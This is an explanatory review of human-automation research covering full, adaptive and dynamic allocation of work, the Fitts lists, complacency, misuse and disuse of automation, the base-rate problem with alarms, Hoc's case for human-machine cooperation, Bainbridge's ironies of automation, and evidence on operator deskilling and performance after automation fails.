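# Criticisms of full automation and the case for adaptive automation and dynamic allocation

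## What are full automation, adaptive automation and dynamic allocation?

Automation gives a machine work that a person did, or could have done. In full automation, the machine carries out a whole function, such as holding an aircraft at a set height, without any human action, although somebody may still have to supervise it. In dynamic allocation, the division of work between person and machine can change while the system runs. Adaptive automation is a form of dynamic allocation in which the machine itself changes the division, for example when its sensors detect signs that the operator has too much to do. Much of the research concerns cockpits, air traffic control rooms and nuclear plants, which are highly automated but still have human operators.

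In a 2002 paper on cooperation between people and machines, the French researchers Jean-Michel Hoc and Serge Debernard described dynamic activity allocation and adaptive automation as reactions to criticisms of full automation. They named complacency and a loss of adaptive power among its drawbacks. Complacency means checking an automated system less than the job requires, so the operator misses its failures or notices them late. Adaptive power, or adaptive capacity, is the ability of people and machines together to handle situations the designers did not foresee.

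For these criticisms they cited Hoc (2000), an article on the move from human-machine interaction to cooperation, and "Parasuraman 1997". The title, volume and pages they list for the second are those of *Humans and Automation* by Parasuraman and Riley (1997), so their reference list leaves out Riley. *Humans and Automation* reviews how operators over-rely on automation or neglect it, and how designers misapply it.

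### Two meanings of "full"

Parasuraman and Riley also provide the usual definition of automation, in which a machine, usually a computer, carries out a function that a human used to carry out. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, note that the Commission's definition doesn't require a human to have performed the function before, because modern plants contain functions that engineers designed for machines from the start. The difference matters in practice because a control loop that nobody ever ran by hand may have no human method to fall back on, unlike a function that people once performed.

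"Full" is the more ambiguous word in "full automation". *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report by ten psychologists to a US aviation board, distinguished four possible future systems. Under "fully automatic control" there would be no human operators, and psychologists would have only production and maintenance left to study. Under "automatic control with human monitoring" the equipment would be just as automatic, but people would watch it, maintain it and take over when it broke down. In one of the other two systems people would keep certain critical functions, and in the other they would do most of the work with better equipment to help them. Yet the report's summary describes a fully automatic system with "man serving chiefly as a monitor", so the term was already being used in both of the first two senses in 1951.

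Which criticisms apply to full automation depends on whether a human still supervises the system. Complacency is a problem only if there is a supervisor, because it means that the person whose job is to check the system checks too little. The criticism about adaptive capacity still applies when there are no operators, since nobody can improvise when something happens that the designers never thought of. A supervisor can improvise, but only if he or she knows what is going on and has kept the skill to act.

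High-risk industries usually use supervised automation. O'Hara and Higgins give several reasons why nuclear plants keep their operators: some decisions have such grave consequences that a human should make them, some tasks are too expensive to automate or lack the necessary sensors, and someone has to handle unforeseen events and automation failures.

Fitts and his co-authors objected to having people monitor machines. They wrote that people on long, inactive watches grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and that a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot make intelligent decisions about it in an emergency. They proposed reversing the roles, so that people would do the work and machines would check them. The railways had done something similar, leaving the movement of trains to people and the prevention of collisions mainly to automatic equipment. Morris Viteles,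 who chaired the committee that submitted the report, warned in his foreword that readers might dispute such a harsh view of human monitors, and added that experiments could settle the matter.

### Static allocation and the Fitts lists

Designers needed a way to divide the work between people and machines. The 1951 report offered two lists, which engineers still call the Fitts lists.

| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | Machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
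|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
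| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Some of the entries were based on measurements. In one flight experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see the instrument panel and timed how long they took to begin a correction. The average was 1.55 seconds, far longer than an autopilot would need. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion. They also warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later, and machines can now do much of what the left-hand column lists, including pattern recognition.

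A designer who takes the lists literally gives each function to the human or the machine, whichever is better at it. This is static allocation, in which designers fix the division of work before the system goes into service. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes two cruder methods of static allocation. Designers can automate everything that technology allows and leave the rest to the operators, or they can automate a function only where a machine costs less than an employee.

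Inagaki collects several kinds of objections to the lists. Some critics found them too general and lacking in numbers. Thomas Sheridan, an influential engineer in the field, pointed out that a designer would need data about the particular context, and that such data mostly do not exist. He still wanted to keep the lists as a reminder that people and machines complement each other.

Inagaki's own objection is that a fixed allocation ignores changes over time. A person who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may not do so after many hours of work, or with only seconds to act. His example is the steering of an airliner. Pilots usually control both the lateral and the vertical path during take-off. They may give the vertical path to the automation in the climb, often give it both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. If designers had to assign each of these two functions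 permanently to either the pilots or the automation, there would be only four possible designs, none of them practical, ranging from an aircraft with no such automation to one whose pilots never steer.

### Moving work while the system runs

Hoc and Debernard cite a 1982 conference paper by Rieger and Greenstein on allocating tasks between human and computer. William Rouse's 1988 paper on "adaptive aiding" is another common reference for the idea that the allocation should change in real time. Rouse, Chu and colleagues, including Greenstein, already held in a 1976 progress report to NASA, *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, that the allocation of decisions between pilot and computer "should be dynamic (i.e. situation dependent)".

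They treated the cockpit as a queue. Tasks arrive at random, like customers, and two very different and imperfect servers, the pilot and the computer, handle them in order of priority. The designer must decide when to switch the computer on and off. Earlier simulations by Rouse had shown that the whole system performed better if the computer's strategy depended on the current state of the aircraft, the pilot and the computer. Experiments with people were only getting under way. In the first, participants would fly a simulated aircraft along a mapped route and watch dials for malfunctions, with no computer aid, while the researchers varied the difficulty of the flying and the rate of malfunctions. A second would add an aid that followed a fixed policy.

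Rouse later dated the concept to 1974 and an Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. According to Inagaki, the investigators found that the pilot and the computer could choose reasonable courses of action that conflicted with each other. Lists of relative strengths gave them little help, because if either party could do a task acceptably, there was no clear reason to assign it permanently to one of them. Raja Parasuraman, writing in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), traces the concept further back, to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. He says the early work was conceptual and analytical, and credits a US Navy programme with starting the experiments that could test it.

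Dynamic allocation is any arrangement in which the division of tasks between the operator and the machine can change during operation, whichever of them changes it. In adaptive automation, the machine changes the division in response to a trigger, which can be an event, such as an emergency, or a measurement, such as a change in the operator's heart rate. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when the division changes. Arrangements also differ in what is reassigned. Designers may define whole tasks in advance for reassignment, or the operator may define a task and delegate a limited part of it to the machine. Hoc and Debernard's paper centres on this contrast.

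Authors use these terms differently. Inagaki calls an allocation adaptive if it follows criteria for improving performance or safety or for adjusting workload. He treats whether the human or the computer should decide on the allocation as a separate question. He also gives an example that is not adaptive even under this broad definition. A strong south wind forces a crew to switch to a runway that lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so the pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly a stressful approach over mountains by hand. The allocation is dynamic because work moved from machine to person during operation. It is not adaptive, because the work was not moved to help the pilots, and the change left them with more to do.

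### Degree of automation, situation awareness and workload

A machine can also take over more or less of a task. Christopher Wickens, in Hancock and colleagues, defines the degree of automation as rising as the machine gains authority and as it takes on later stages of the work. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

When an aircraft is heading for a mountain, instruments that register its position and height automate the gathering of information. A more capable system also automates part of the analysis by comparing these readings with a stored map and colouring the terrain on the pilot's display red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft. A "pull up" warning also automates the decision, though the pilot still has to carry it out. Inagaki reports that on some combat aircraft the computer flies the manoeuvre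 itself if the pilot does not respond.

Researchers often describe a machine's authority using a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and from level 7 upwards it acts without asking. Inagaki places the combat aircraft at level 6. The upper levels differ largely in what the person is told. At level 7 the computer always reports what it has done, at level 9 it reports only if its program selects the event for reporting, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Supervision therefore becomes harder towards the top of the scale, even though the machine already does all the work at level 7.

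Researchers commonly track the operator's situation awareness and workload. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next, while workload is the mental demand of a task. On the conventional view, which Wickens summarises in Hancock and colleagues, more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but it also reduces situation awareness, so the operator copes worse when the automation fails. This is partly because of complacency and partly because people remember actions less well when they did not generate them. Wickens finds this account elegant but possibly too simple, since he and colleagues reported in 2010 that a higher degree of automation did not always worsen the response to failure.

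Automation bias is closely related to complacency. Operators show this bias when they use a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing information themselves.

### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Researchers can't make real airliners fail to test which pilots notice, so many of the experiments use a simplified flight simulation called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) described it for NASA. Participants keep a moving target centred with a joystick, watch gauges for faults, manage fuel and answer simulated calls from air traffic control, all at the same time. Vogl (2024) lists the same four tasks for a more recent version, so the design has lasted more than thirty years.

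The battery is useful for studying complacency because the experimenter can either automate a task or leave it to the participant. For example, the experimenter can have the computer monitor the gauges, program it to miss a fault, and record whether the participant notices the fault while busy with the other tasks. The software scores each task separately, and the experimenter can pause it to collect workload ratings. Comstock and Arnegard designed the battery so that non-pilots could take part, which makes experiments far easier to run. It also limits how far the results apply to a cockpit, because volunteers at a desktop computer lack a pilot's training and reasons to keep checking.

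## What did Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Hoc (2000) object to?

Hoc and Debernard cited two papers to support the case against full automation, but the papers cover different problems. Parasuraman and Riley wrote about whether people switch automation on, how closely they check it, and whether they believe its alarms. Hoc wrote about what happens when a person and a machine both act on something that neither fully controls.

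Scerbo and Mouloua (1998) wrote in the conference proceedings *Automation Technology and Human Performance* that automation had brought many of the promised gains in efficiency but had fallen short on safety and on reducing workload.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley define use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk can all influence that decision, but it is hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much.

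*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, switching whenever they liked. One subsystem failed from time to time in either mode. Some participants preferred manual control and others preferred automation, and most kept to their choice for the whole session, even after failures. They rarely took over after a failure and handed the work back later, although this might be expected from Bonnie Muir's earlier prediction that trust would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly. This is a problem for adaptable automation, which relies on operators to change the division of work when circumstances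 change.

Misuse is relying on automation too much. According to Parasuraman and Riley, it can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. A failure of monitoring led to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for at least a day.

Dzindolet and colleagues open their report with an example of a biased decision. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, through a valley when its crew typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer. The computer listed the nearby beacons that matched, and the crew picked the first one out of habit. That beacon was in Bogotá, behind them. The computer began to turn the aircraft towards it, and shortly afterwards the aircraft hit a mountain. The crew relied too much on the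 list, but the system's designers had also made it possible for the wrong beacon to appear first.

Disuse is the opposite failing, in which people neglect automation that would help them. Some paper mill operators, for instance, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which 67% of college students ignored a computer aid's decisions, even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

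The same group's experiments suggest that a small change in procedure can move people from one failing to the other. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, each for three quarters of a second. About half showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. A computer program also judged whether a soldier was there.

In one experiment the students saw the program's verdict before they gave their own. The program was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Students answered wrongly in 27% of cases where the program was wrong and 13% of cases where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues take this to mean that misuse was more common than disuse.

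In other experiments the students answered first and saw the program's answer afterwards. At the end they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen photographs. Even among students who learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, 23% of participants explained that they trusted the program less than themselves.

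The gap between 27% and 13% doesn't prove that the students relied on the program too much, since anyone who sensibly follows a program that is right 90% of the time will make more mistakes on the photographs it gets wrong. The second result is more convincing, because the pattern was the same at every level of reliability, even though a program that is right only 60% of the time deserves much less weight. But Dzindolet and colleagues point out that the students learned the program's reliability only early in the task, and that regular reminders might have changed the result.

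In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, designers and managers abuse automation when they automate functions "without due regard for the consequences for human performance". The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, made up of whatever the machine can't do. Inagaki's example of designers who automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operators fits this description.

A fatal accident on the Washington subway is a plausible case. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), a train failed to stop at the last station on the Red Line on 6 January 1996. It ran about 470 feet past the platform into the rail yard and hit an empty train, killing the operator. The subway's management had made automatic operation standard in all weather, including snow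 like that evening's, so the operator was no longer allowed to decide when conditions required him to drive by hand.

Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If managers insist on automatic operation, operators get little practice at anything else and have good reason to leave the automation on, even when it performs badly. If designers install an alarm that sounds constantly, operators learn to ignore it. In both cases, an investigator who looks only at the last few minutes before an accident will see an operator's mistake, although much earlier design or management decisions created the conditions for it. Riley's talk at the 1998 conference was titled "Why Eliminating the Human Operator Does Not Eliminate Human Error". Designers and managers also make errors, which remain in the system after the operator is removed.

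### Why operators ignore alarms

Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause of disuse of automation. Designers who set an alarm's threshold must trade false alarms against missed hazards, and they often fail to consider the base rate, which is how frequently the hazard occurs.

Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 periods of operation, and a seemingly good alarm detects 99% of hazards and sounds falsely in 5% of safe periods. Over 100,000 periods, there will be 100 hazards, and the alarm will catch 99 of them. It will also sound in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe periods. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, will therefore be true.

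The general formula is

share of alarms that are true = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d is the proportion of hazards that the alarm detects, and f is the proportion of safe periods in which it sounds. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Hazard present in | Hazards detected | Safe periods with a false alarm | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
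| 1 in 1,000 periods | 99% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 periods | 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 periods | 99% | 1% | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 periods | 99% | 0.1% | 49.8% |
| 1 in 100 periods | 99% | 5% | 16.7% |

Perfect detection makes almost no difference. For even half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 1,000, roughly the base rate of the hazard. Parasuraman and two colleagues made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false alarm rate may be wrong most times it sounds.

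If each period in the example lasts a minute, an operator will hear about 24 alarms in an eight-hour shift, and a true one about once every two shifts. Each false alarm interrupts other work, and the operator learns that nothing happens when an alarm goes unanswered. Psychologists call the result the cry-wolf effect.

Ignoring the alarm may still be a mistake, because the chance of a hazard rises from 1 in 1,000 before it sounds to about 1 in 51 afterwards. The operator should check unless the burden of checking is greater than about a fiftieth of the harm a check could prevent. In a nuclear plant or a cockpit, the burden will usually be far smaller than that, but an operator who is busy with several other tasks will find it hard to keep checking after fifty false alarms in a row.

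In a 1993 survey about a collision-avoidance system, pilots reported deliberately not following about a quarter of the avoidance manoeuvres it commanded. Some may have had good reasons, such as being able to see the other aircraft, so the figure can't be read as a measure of disuse.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that designers typically make alarms sensitive, by setting a low threshold, because they assume that missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. That would be correct if the alarm worked alone, but it works with a person, who may stop listening. Robert Sorkin and David Woods showed in a 1985 analysis that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not always the best for the alarm and operator together. The two together may do better than the operator alone only if false alarms are fairly rare.

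To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that operators respond to only half of the alarms in the example. They will then deal with about 50 of every 100 hazards, although the alarm detects 99. A designer could raise the threshold so that the alarm detects only 90 hazards but sounds in 1% of safe periods. If operators then respond to nine alarms out of ten, they will deal with 81 hazards, so the system will be safer even though the alarm detects fewer hazards.

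Another possible remedy is to tell people how reliable the alarm is. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 study by James Bliss and others in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the cry-wolf effect. This should help most when the alarm is more reliable than people think, and is less promising when 98% of alarms really are false.

If the response to an alarm is cheap and harmless, fully automating it removes the problem of disuse, because a machine keeps responding however many alarms are false. If the response is expensive or dangerous, as with emergency braking on a motorway, the machine will carry it out unnecessarily about fifty times for every real hazard. The base rate is therefore an argument against automating the alarm and expecting a person to take every warning seriously, but not against full automation in general.

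### Hoc's case for a partner

Hoc (2000), in *From human-machine interaction to human-machine cooperation*, began by noting that research on computer interfaces had been limited mostly to static situations, in which the user fully controls the computer. A document in a word processor, for example, stays as it is until somebody edits it. Since the 1960s this research had tried to make computers friendly, usable and transparent, mostly for clerical work, programming and design.

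Aircraft, industrial plants and stock exchanges are dynamic. They keep changing when nobody touches the controls, and uncertain factors such as weather affect them. Modern machines act on these systems directly, as people used to, instead of only processing information about them. The operator's job can range from supervising the machines when all is well to taking control after an incident.

Hoc concluded that designers must preserve "degrees of freedom" so that people and machines can adapt to unforeseen events. Designers could in principle list every possible event in a fully controlled process and prepare a response to each, but the list for a partly controlled process will be incomplete, and handling an unlisted event requires options that the system has not already used up. An air traffic controller who has packed aircraft as closely as the rules allow has nowhere to put one that declares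 an emergency, whereas a gap in the traffic would let the controller improvise. Christopher Wickens, writing in Scerbo and Mouloua, describes how controllers balance safety against efficiency, and how they follow procedures in routine situations but solve problems creatively in novel ones.

The gap left as spare room in the traffic is also an unused landing slot. Automation makes it tempting to close such gaps, because the machine can work reliably with smaller margins as long as conditions stay within its design. A fixed division of labour removes another kind of spare room, because if only the machine can do a task, nobody can take over when it fails.

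Hoc lists four failures in the relationship between people and machines: loss of expertise, misplaced trust, complacency and loss of adaptability. People lose expertise when a machine does the work that kept them in practice, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Trust is misplaced when it is too high or too low for what the machine can do.

These failures can reinforce one another. An operator who has lost the skill to do a task has good reason to trust the machine's performance over their own. The operator then intervenes less, gets less practice, and becomes less able to notice the machine's errors. When something unforeseen happens, the operator can provide little of the flexibility they were there to provide.

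Hoc's list partly overlaps with Parasuraman and Riley's terms. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse, and complacency is misuse by someone whose job is to monitor. Loss of expertise and loss of adaptability have no direct equivalent among the four terms, which classify decisions about automation. An operator who consistently makes sensible decisions about when to rely on a machine can still lose the skill to work without it over the years.

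Hoc's remedy was to design the machine as a partner rather than as a tool, which is how people usually think of it. An autopilot or a plant controller acts to maintain a target, so it can help or hinder the person beside it, whereas a tool does nothing until somebody picks it up. A 1998 conference paper from the same line of research, *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, defines two agents as cooperating if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and if each tries to detect and deal with such interference.

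The 1998 paper also sets three conditions for a machine to support decisions cooperatively. The machine must have enough know-how to solve problems by itself, it must have the separate ability to cooperate, and the organisation must have a structure that brings the person and the machine together. Engineers can improve the know-how without improving the cooperation, just as they can improve an alarm's detection rate while its users stop listening to it.

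Hoc, Young and Blosseville later applied the framework to driving in *Cooperation between drivers and automation* (2009). They treated the driver and the car's automation as separate agents that work on a common task and can interfere with each other. Interference is useful when each checks the other, as when a car warns a driver who is drifting out of a lane. It is harmful when they conflict, for example if the car brakes to keep its distance just as the driver accelerates to overtake. The three suggested that many of the psychological problems with automation in cars come from poor communication between driver and machine. If so, better communication might solve problems that designers would otherwise tackle by automating less.

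In the Cali accident, for example, the flight computer accepted a selection that turned the aircraft away from its destination while it was descending in a valley. By the 1998 definition, this was interference between the crew's goal and the computer's, and neither side detected it in time. A more cooperative system might have compared the selected beacon with the planned route and prompted the crew to confirm such a large change, without taking away any of their automation.

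### Authority without responsibility

The partnership that Hoc describes is unequal, because a machine can hold authority but not responsibility. Authority is the power to decide and act. Designers give it to a machine whenever they let it act without asking, as they do from level 7 upwards on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Responsibility means having to answer for the result. An autopilot can't explain itself to an inquiry, lose a licence or compensate a victim, so responsibility stays with people.

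This is a problem when designers give a machine authority but leave the operator responsible, because the operator then has to answer for actions that he or she did not choose and perhaps could not have stopped. To be responsible, the operator needs to understand what the machine is doing and have the means and time to overrule it. A two-second veto window formally meets this requirement but is too short in practice.

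Operators may also feel less responsible than they are. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which concentrates on military systems, Mary Cummings argues that computer aids can weaken a user's sense of moral agency, especially if the user sees the interface as a legitimate authority. She warns that the interface can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they do. Her warning is also a problem for Hoc's approach, since users may defer to a machine that behaves like a competent colleague.

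Society could hold the manufacturer, or the company that runs the machine, responsible for what a fully automatic system does, so the distinction between authority and responsibility does not show that every system needs an operator. Parasuraman and Riley's concept of abuse already suggests such a shift in responsibility, because they use it to trace some operators' failings to designers and managers.

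### Whether either paper rules out full automation

Parasuraman and Riley define abuse as automation by designers and managers without due regard for the people who will work with the result, so they do not reject full automation as such. They recommend better system design, effective training, and judicious policies and procedures, none of which requires a machine to give up a function. Designers, for example, could take the base rate into account when setting alarm thresholds. They could also make it obvious what the automation is currently doing, since Parasuraman and Riley name the visibility of its state as one of the factors in how well people monitor it. A company could let its train drivers decide when the weather calls for manual control.

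Parasuraman and Riley (1997) criticize supervised automation. A reader could accept all of their criticism and conclude that designers should remove the supervisor wherever they safely can.

Hoc's argument is harder to answer by removing the operators, because the uncertainty he starts from remains without them. But his argument is weak for a process that really is fully controlled. He also wants both people and machines to be able to adapt, so a machine that could handle unforeseen events would meet at least part of his objection.

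Hoc therefore called for a new way of thinking about function allocation and for machines that can cooperate, an approach he went on to study in air traffic control. Designers use Fitts-style lists to judge whether the human or the machine is better at a task. Under Hoc's framework, they also consider whether each can notice when the other is in difficulty and do something about it, which is hard to arrange if they have fixed the division of work in advance.

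Dynamic allocation addresses some of these complaints better than others. Giving operators regular turns at a task could keep them in practice and give them a reason to pay attention, but it does not help with an alarm that is wrong 98% of the time. Adaptive automation may even have the same base-rate problem, because a trigger meant to detect an overloaded operator is itself a kind of alarm. If overload is rare, even a fairly accurate trigger will mostly move work between person and machine unnecessarily.

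## Does automation leave people less able to handle the unexpected?

Giving operators regular turns at a task is worthwhile only if they lose something without that practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what they could lose, seventeen years before Hoc listed loss of expertise and loss of adaptability among the failures of automated systems. She wrote mainly about process plants, where computers were taking over manual control from operators.

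### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system. But the designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The designers also leave operators with the tasks they could not automate, which Parasuraman and Riley later classed as abuse of automation, and may give little thought to helping operators do those tasks.

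The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong, which requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner tends to make the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are making the process swing.

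An operator who takes over during an unusual fault must also understand how the process behaves in order to work out a response. Bainbridge argued that people develop this understanding only by using it and seeing the results, and recall it well only if they use it often. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand and had skills that later generations of operators would not have.

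Finally, the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. In manually controlled plants, operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from a computer immediately has to act on much less information.

Automation hands control to the operator when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but will probably be neither.

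Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, it should stop automatically. If the process can safely wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Where engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For cases in between, operators can practice emergency actions on a realistic simulator until they can perform them without thinking, which leaves more time for diagnosis.

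She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impossible. Better automation does not reduce the need for training. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene and so learn almost nothing from daily work.

Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it makes three claims that can be true or false separately: skill fades, people take over without an adequate picture of the situation, and some events fall outside every rule, whether a programmer wrote it for the machine or a manager wrote it for the operator. A pilot who flies by hand every week but has paid no attention for the past hour has the skill to take over but doesn't know the current situation. An attentive trainee has the opposite problem. Either may be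 stuck if no procedure fits.

### Fading skill

People get worse at tasks they stop practising, though not always by much. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) re-plots data from a 1958 experiment in which 300 people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead despite disturbances. Half practised for one hour and half for eight, and they came back after anything from a day to two years. Those who had been away for one or two years started below their old standard but recovered in about 15 minutes.

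How reassuring this is depends on the job. An operator can fit in fifteen minutes of practice before a shift, but not a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected. The task may also make people's memory for skills look better than it is. According to de Winter and colleagues, people retain continuous tracking skills well but forget step-by-step procedures more readily, and much of what an operator does after a failure is procedural.

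Evidence that automation itself causes the loss is much weaker. A good test would require one group to stop using automation for a long period while another kept using it, which few airlines or plants could arrange. De Winter and colleagues found only correlational evidence. In one simulator study, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings a year. But the two groups flew aircraft of different weight classes, and the long-haul pilots may have had less manual practice to begin with, so the difference may not reflect lost skill. Even without better evidence, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines in 2017 to permit and encourage manual flying when conditions allow, which is close to what Bainbridge had proposed for plants.

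The best-known evidence about current AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspected growths on the screen. Doctors then used the software for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with unaided ones from the three months after.

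Before they began using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Because the study was observational, something other than the software may have changed between the two periods. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Another reason for caution is that doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is better than they managed unaided in the same months but worse than before the software arrived. Either their own searching had declined by more than the software added, or the later patients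 were harder to examine or had fewer adenomas to find.

Even if the software was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, particularly as the doctors still did almost half of their examinations unaided. They may have kept the skill but lost the habit of searching hard because they were used to software that showed them where to look. If so, the habit might return within days of switching the software off, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

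### Taking over without a picture of the situation

Researchers have studied sudden takeovers far more than long-term skill loss, because an experimenter can switch the automation off after an hour and see what happens. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe the conventional view in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A higher degree of automation ("DOA") helps in routine work but hurts performance when the automation fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall."

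The main evidence for this lumberjack effect is a meta-analysis that the group published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects in a usable form, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked them again by how well people did, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

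tau = (A − D) ÷ √(P × Q)

A is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that are in opposite orders. P is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and Q is the number that differ in performance. Tau is +1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes with worse.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
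|---|---|---|
| Routine performance with working automation | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, lower workload, poorer situation awareness and poorer performance after the automation failed. The evidence is strongest for routine performance. The result for situation awareness was barely statistically significant, and the result for workload fell just short of significance.

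These figures show how consistent the trade-off is, but not how large it is. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly worse after a breakdown only with the highest. Then A is 0, D is 2, P is 3 and Q is 2, so tau is −2 ÷ √6, or −0.82. It would be −0.82 whether those people were 5% slower or five times slower. A designer weighing a daily gain against a rare loss needs to know how large each one is.

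The group also separately analysed six experiments in which the more automated condition went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. Across these, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The group attributes this to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they choose the actions themselves. The idea is plausible, but only half of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 must come from very few experiments.

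One of the six doesn't quite fit the explanation. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a remote space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. When one of nine possible faults set off an alarm, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60 seconds the repair took. Throughout, the student also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and do another side task.

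Some students worked without help, and the others had one of three computer aids. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis, the next also listed actions for the student to carry out, and the most automated carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed the plan. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. When the students had to go back to managing faults by hand, only those who had used the most automated aid had trouble. Students who had carried out actions chosen by their aid did not, so in this experiment carrying out the actions seems to have protected people more than choosing them.

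An earlier experiment with a version of the same simulation had the opposite result. According to Manzey and colleagues, Lorenz and three co-workers (2002) compared an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions with one that also carried out those actions unless the operator vetoed them. After the aid broke down completely, the people who had used the more automated version coped better. They had spent more of their time checking the aid's diagnoses, and so had maintained their own understanding of what was wrong. Manzey and colleagues warn that the result is hard to interpret because the fixed veto interval put the groups under different time pressure and participants improved a lot with practice.

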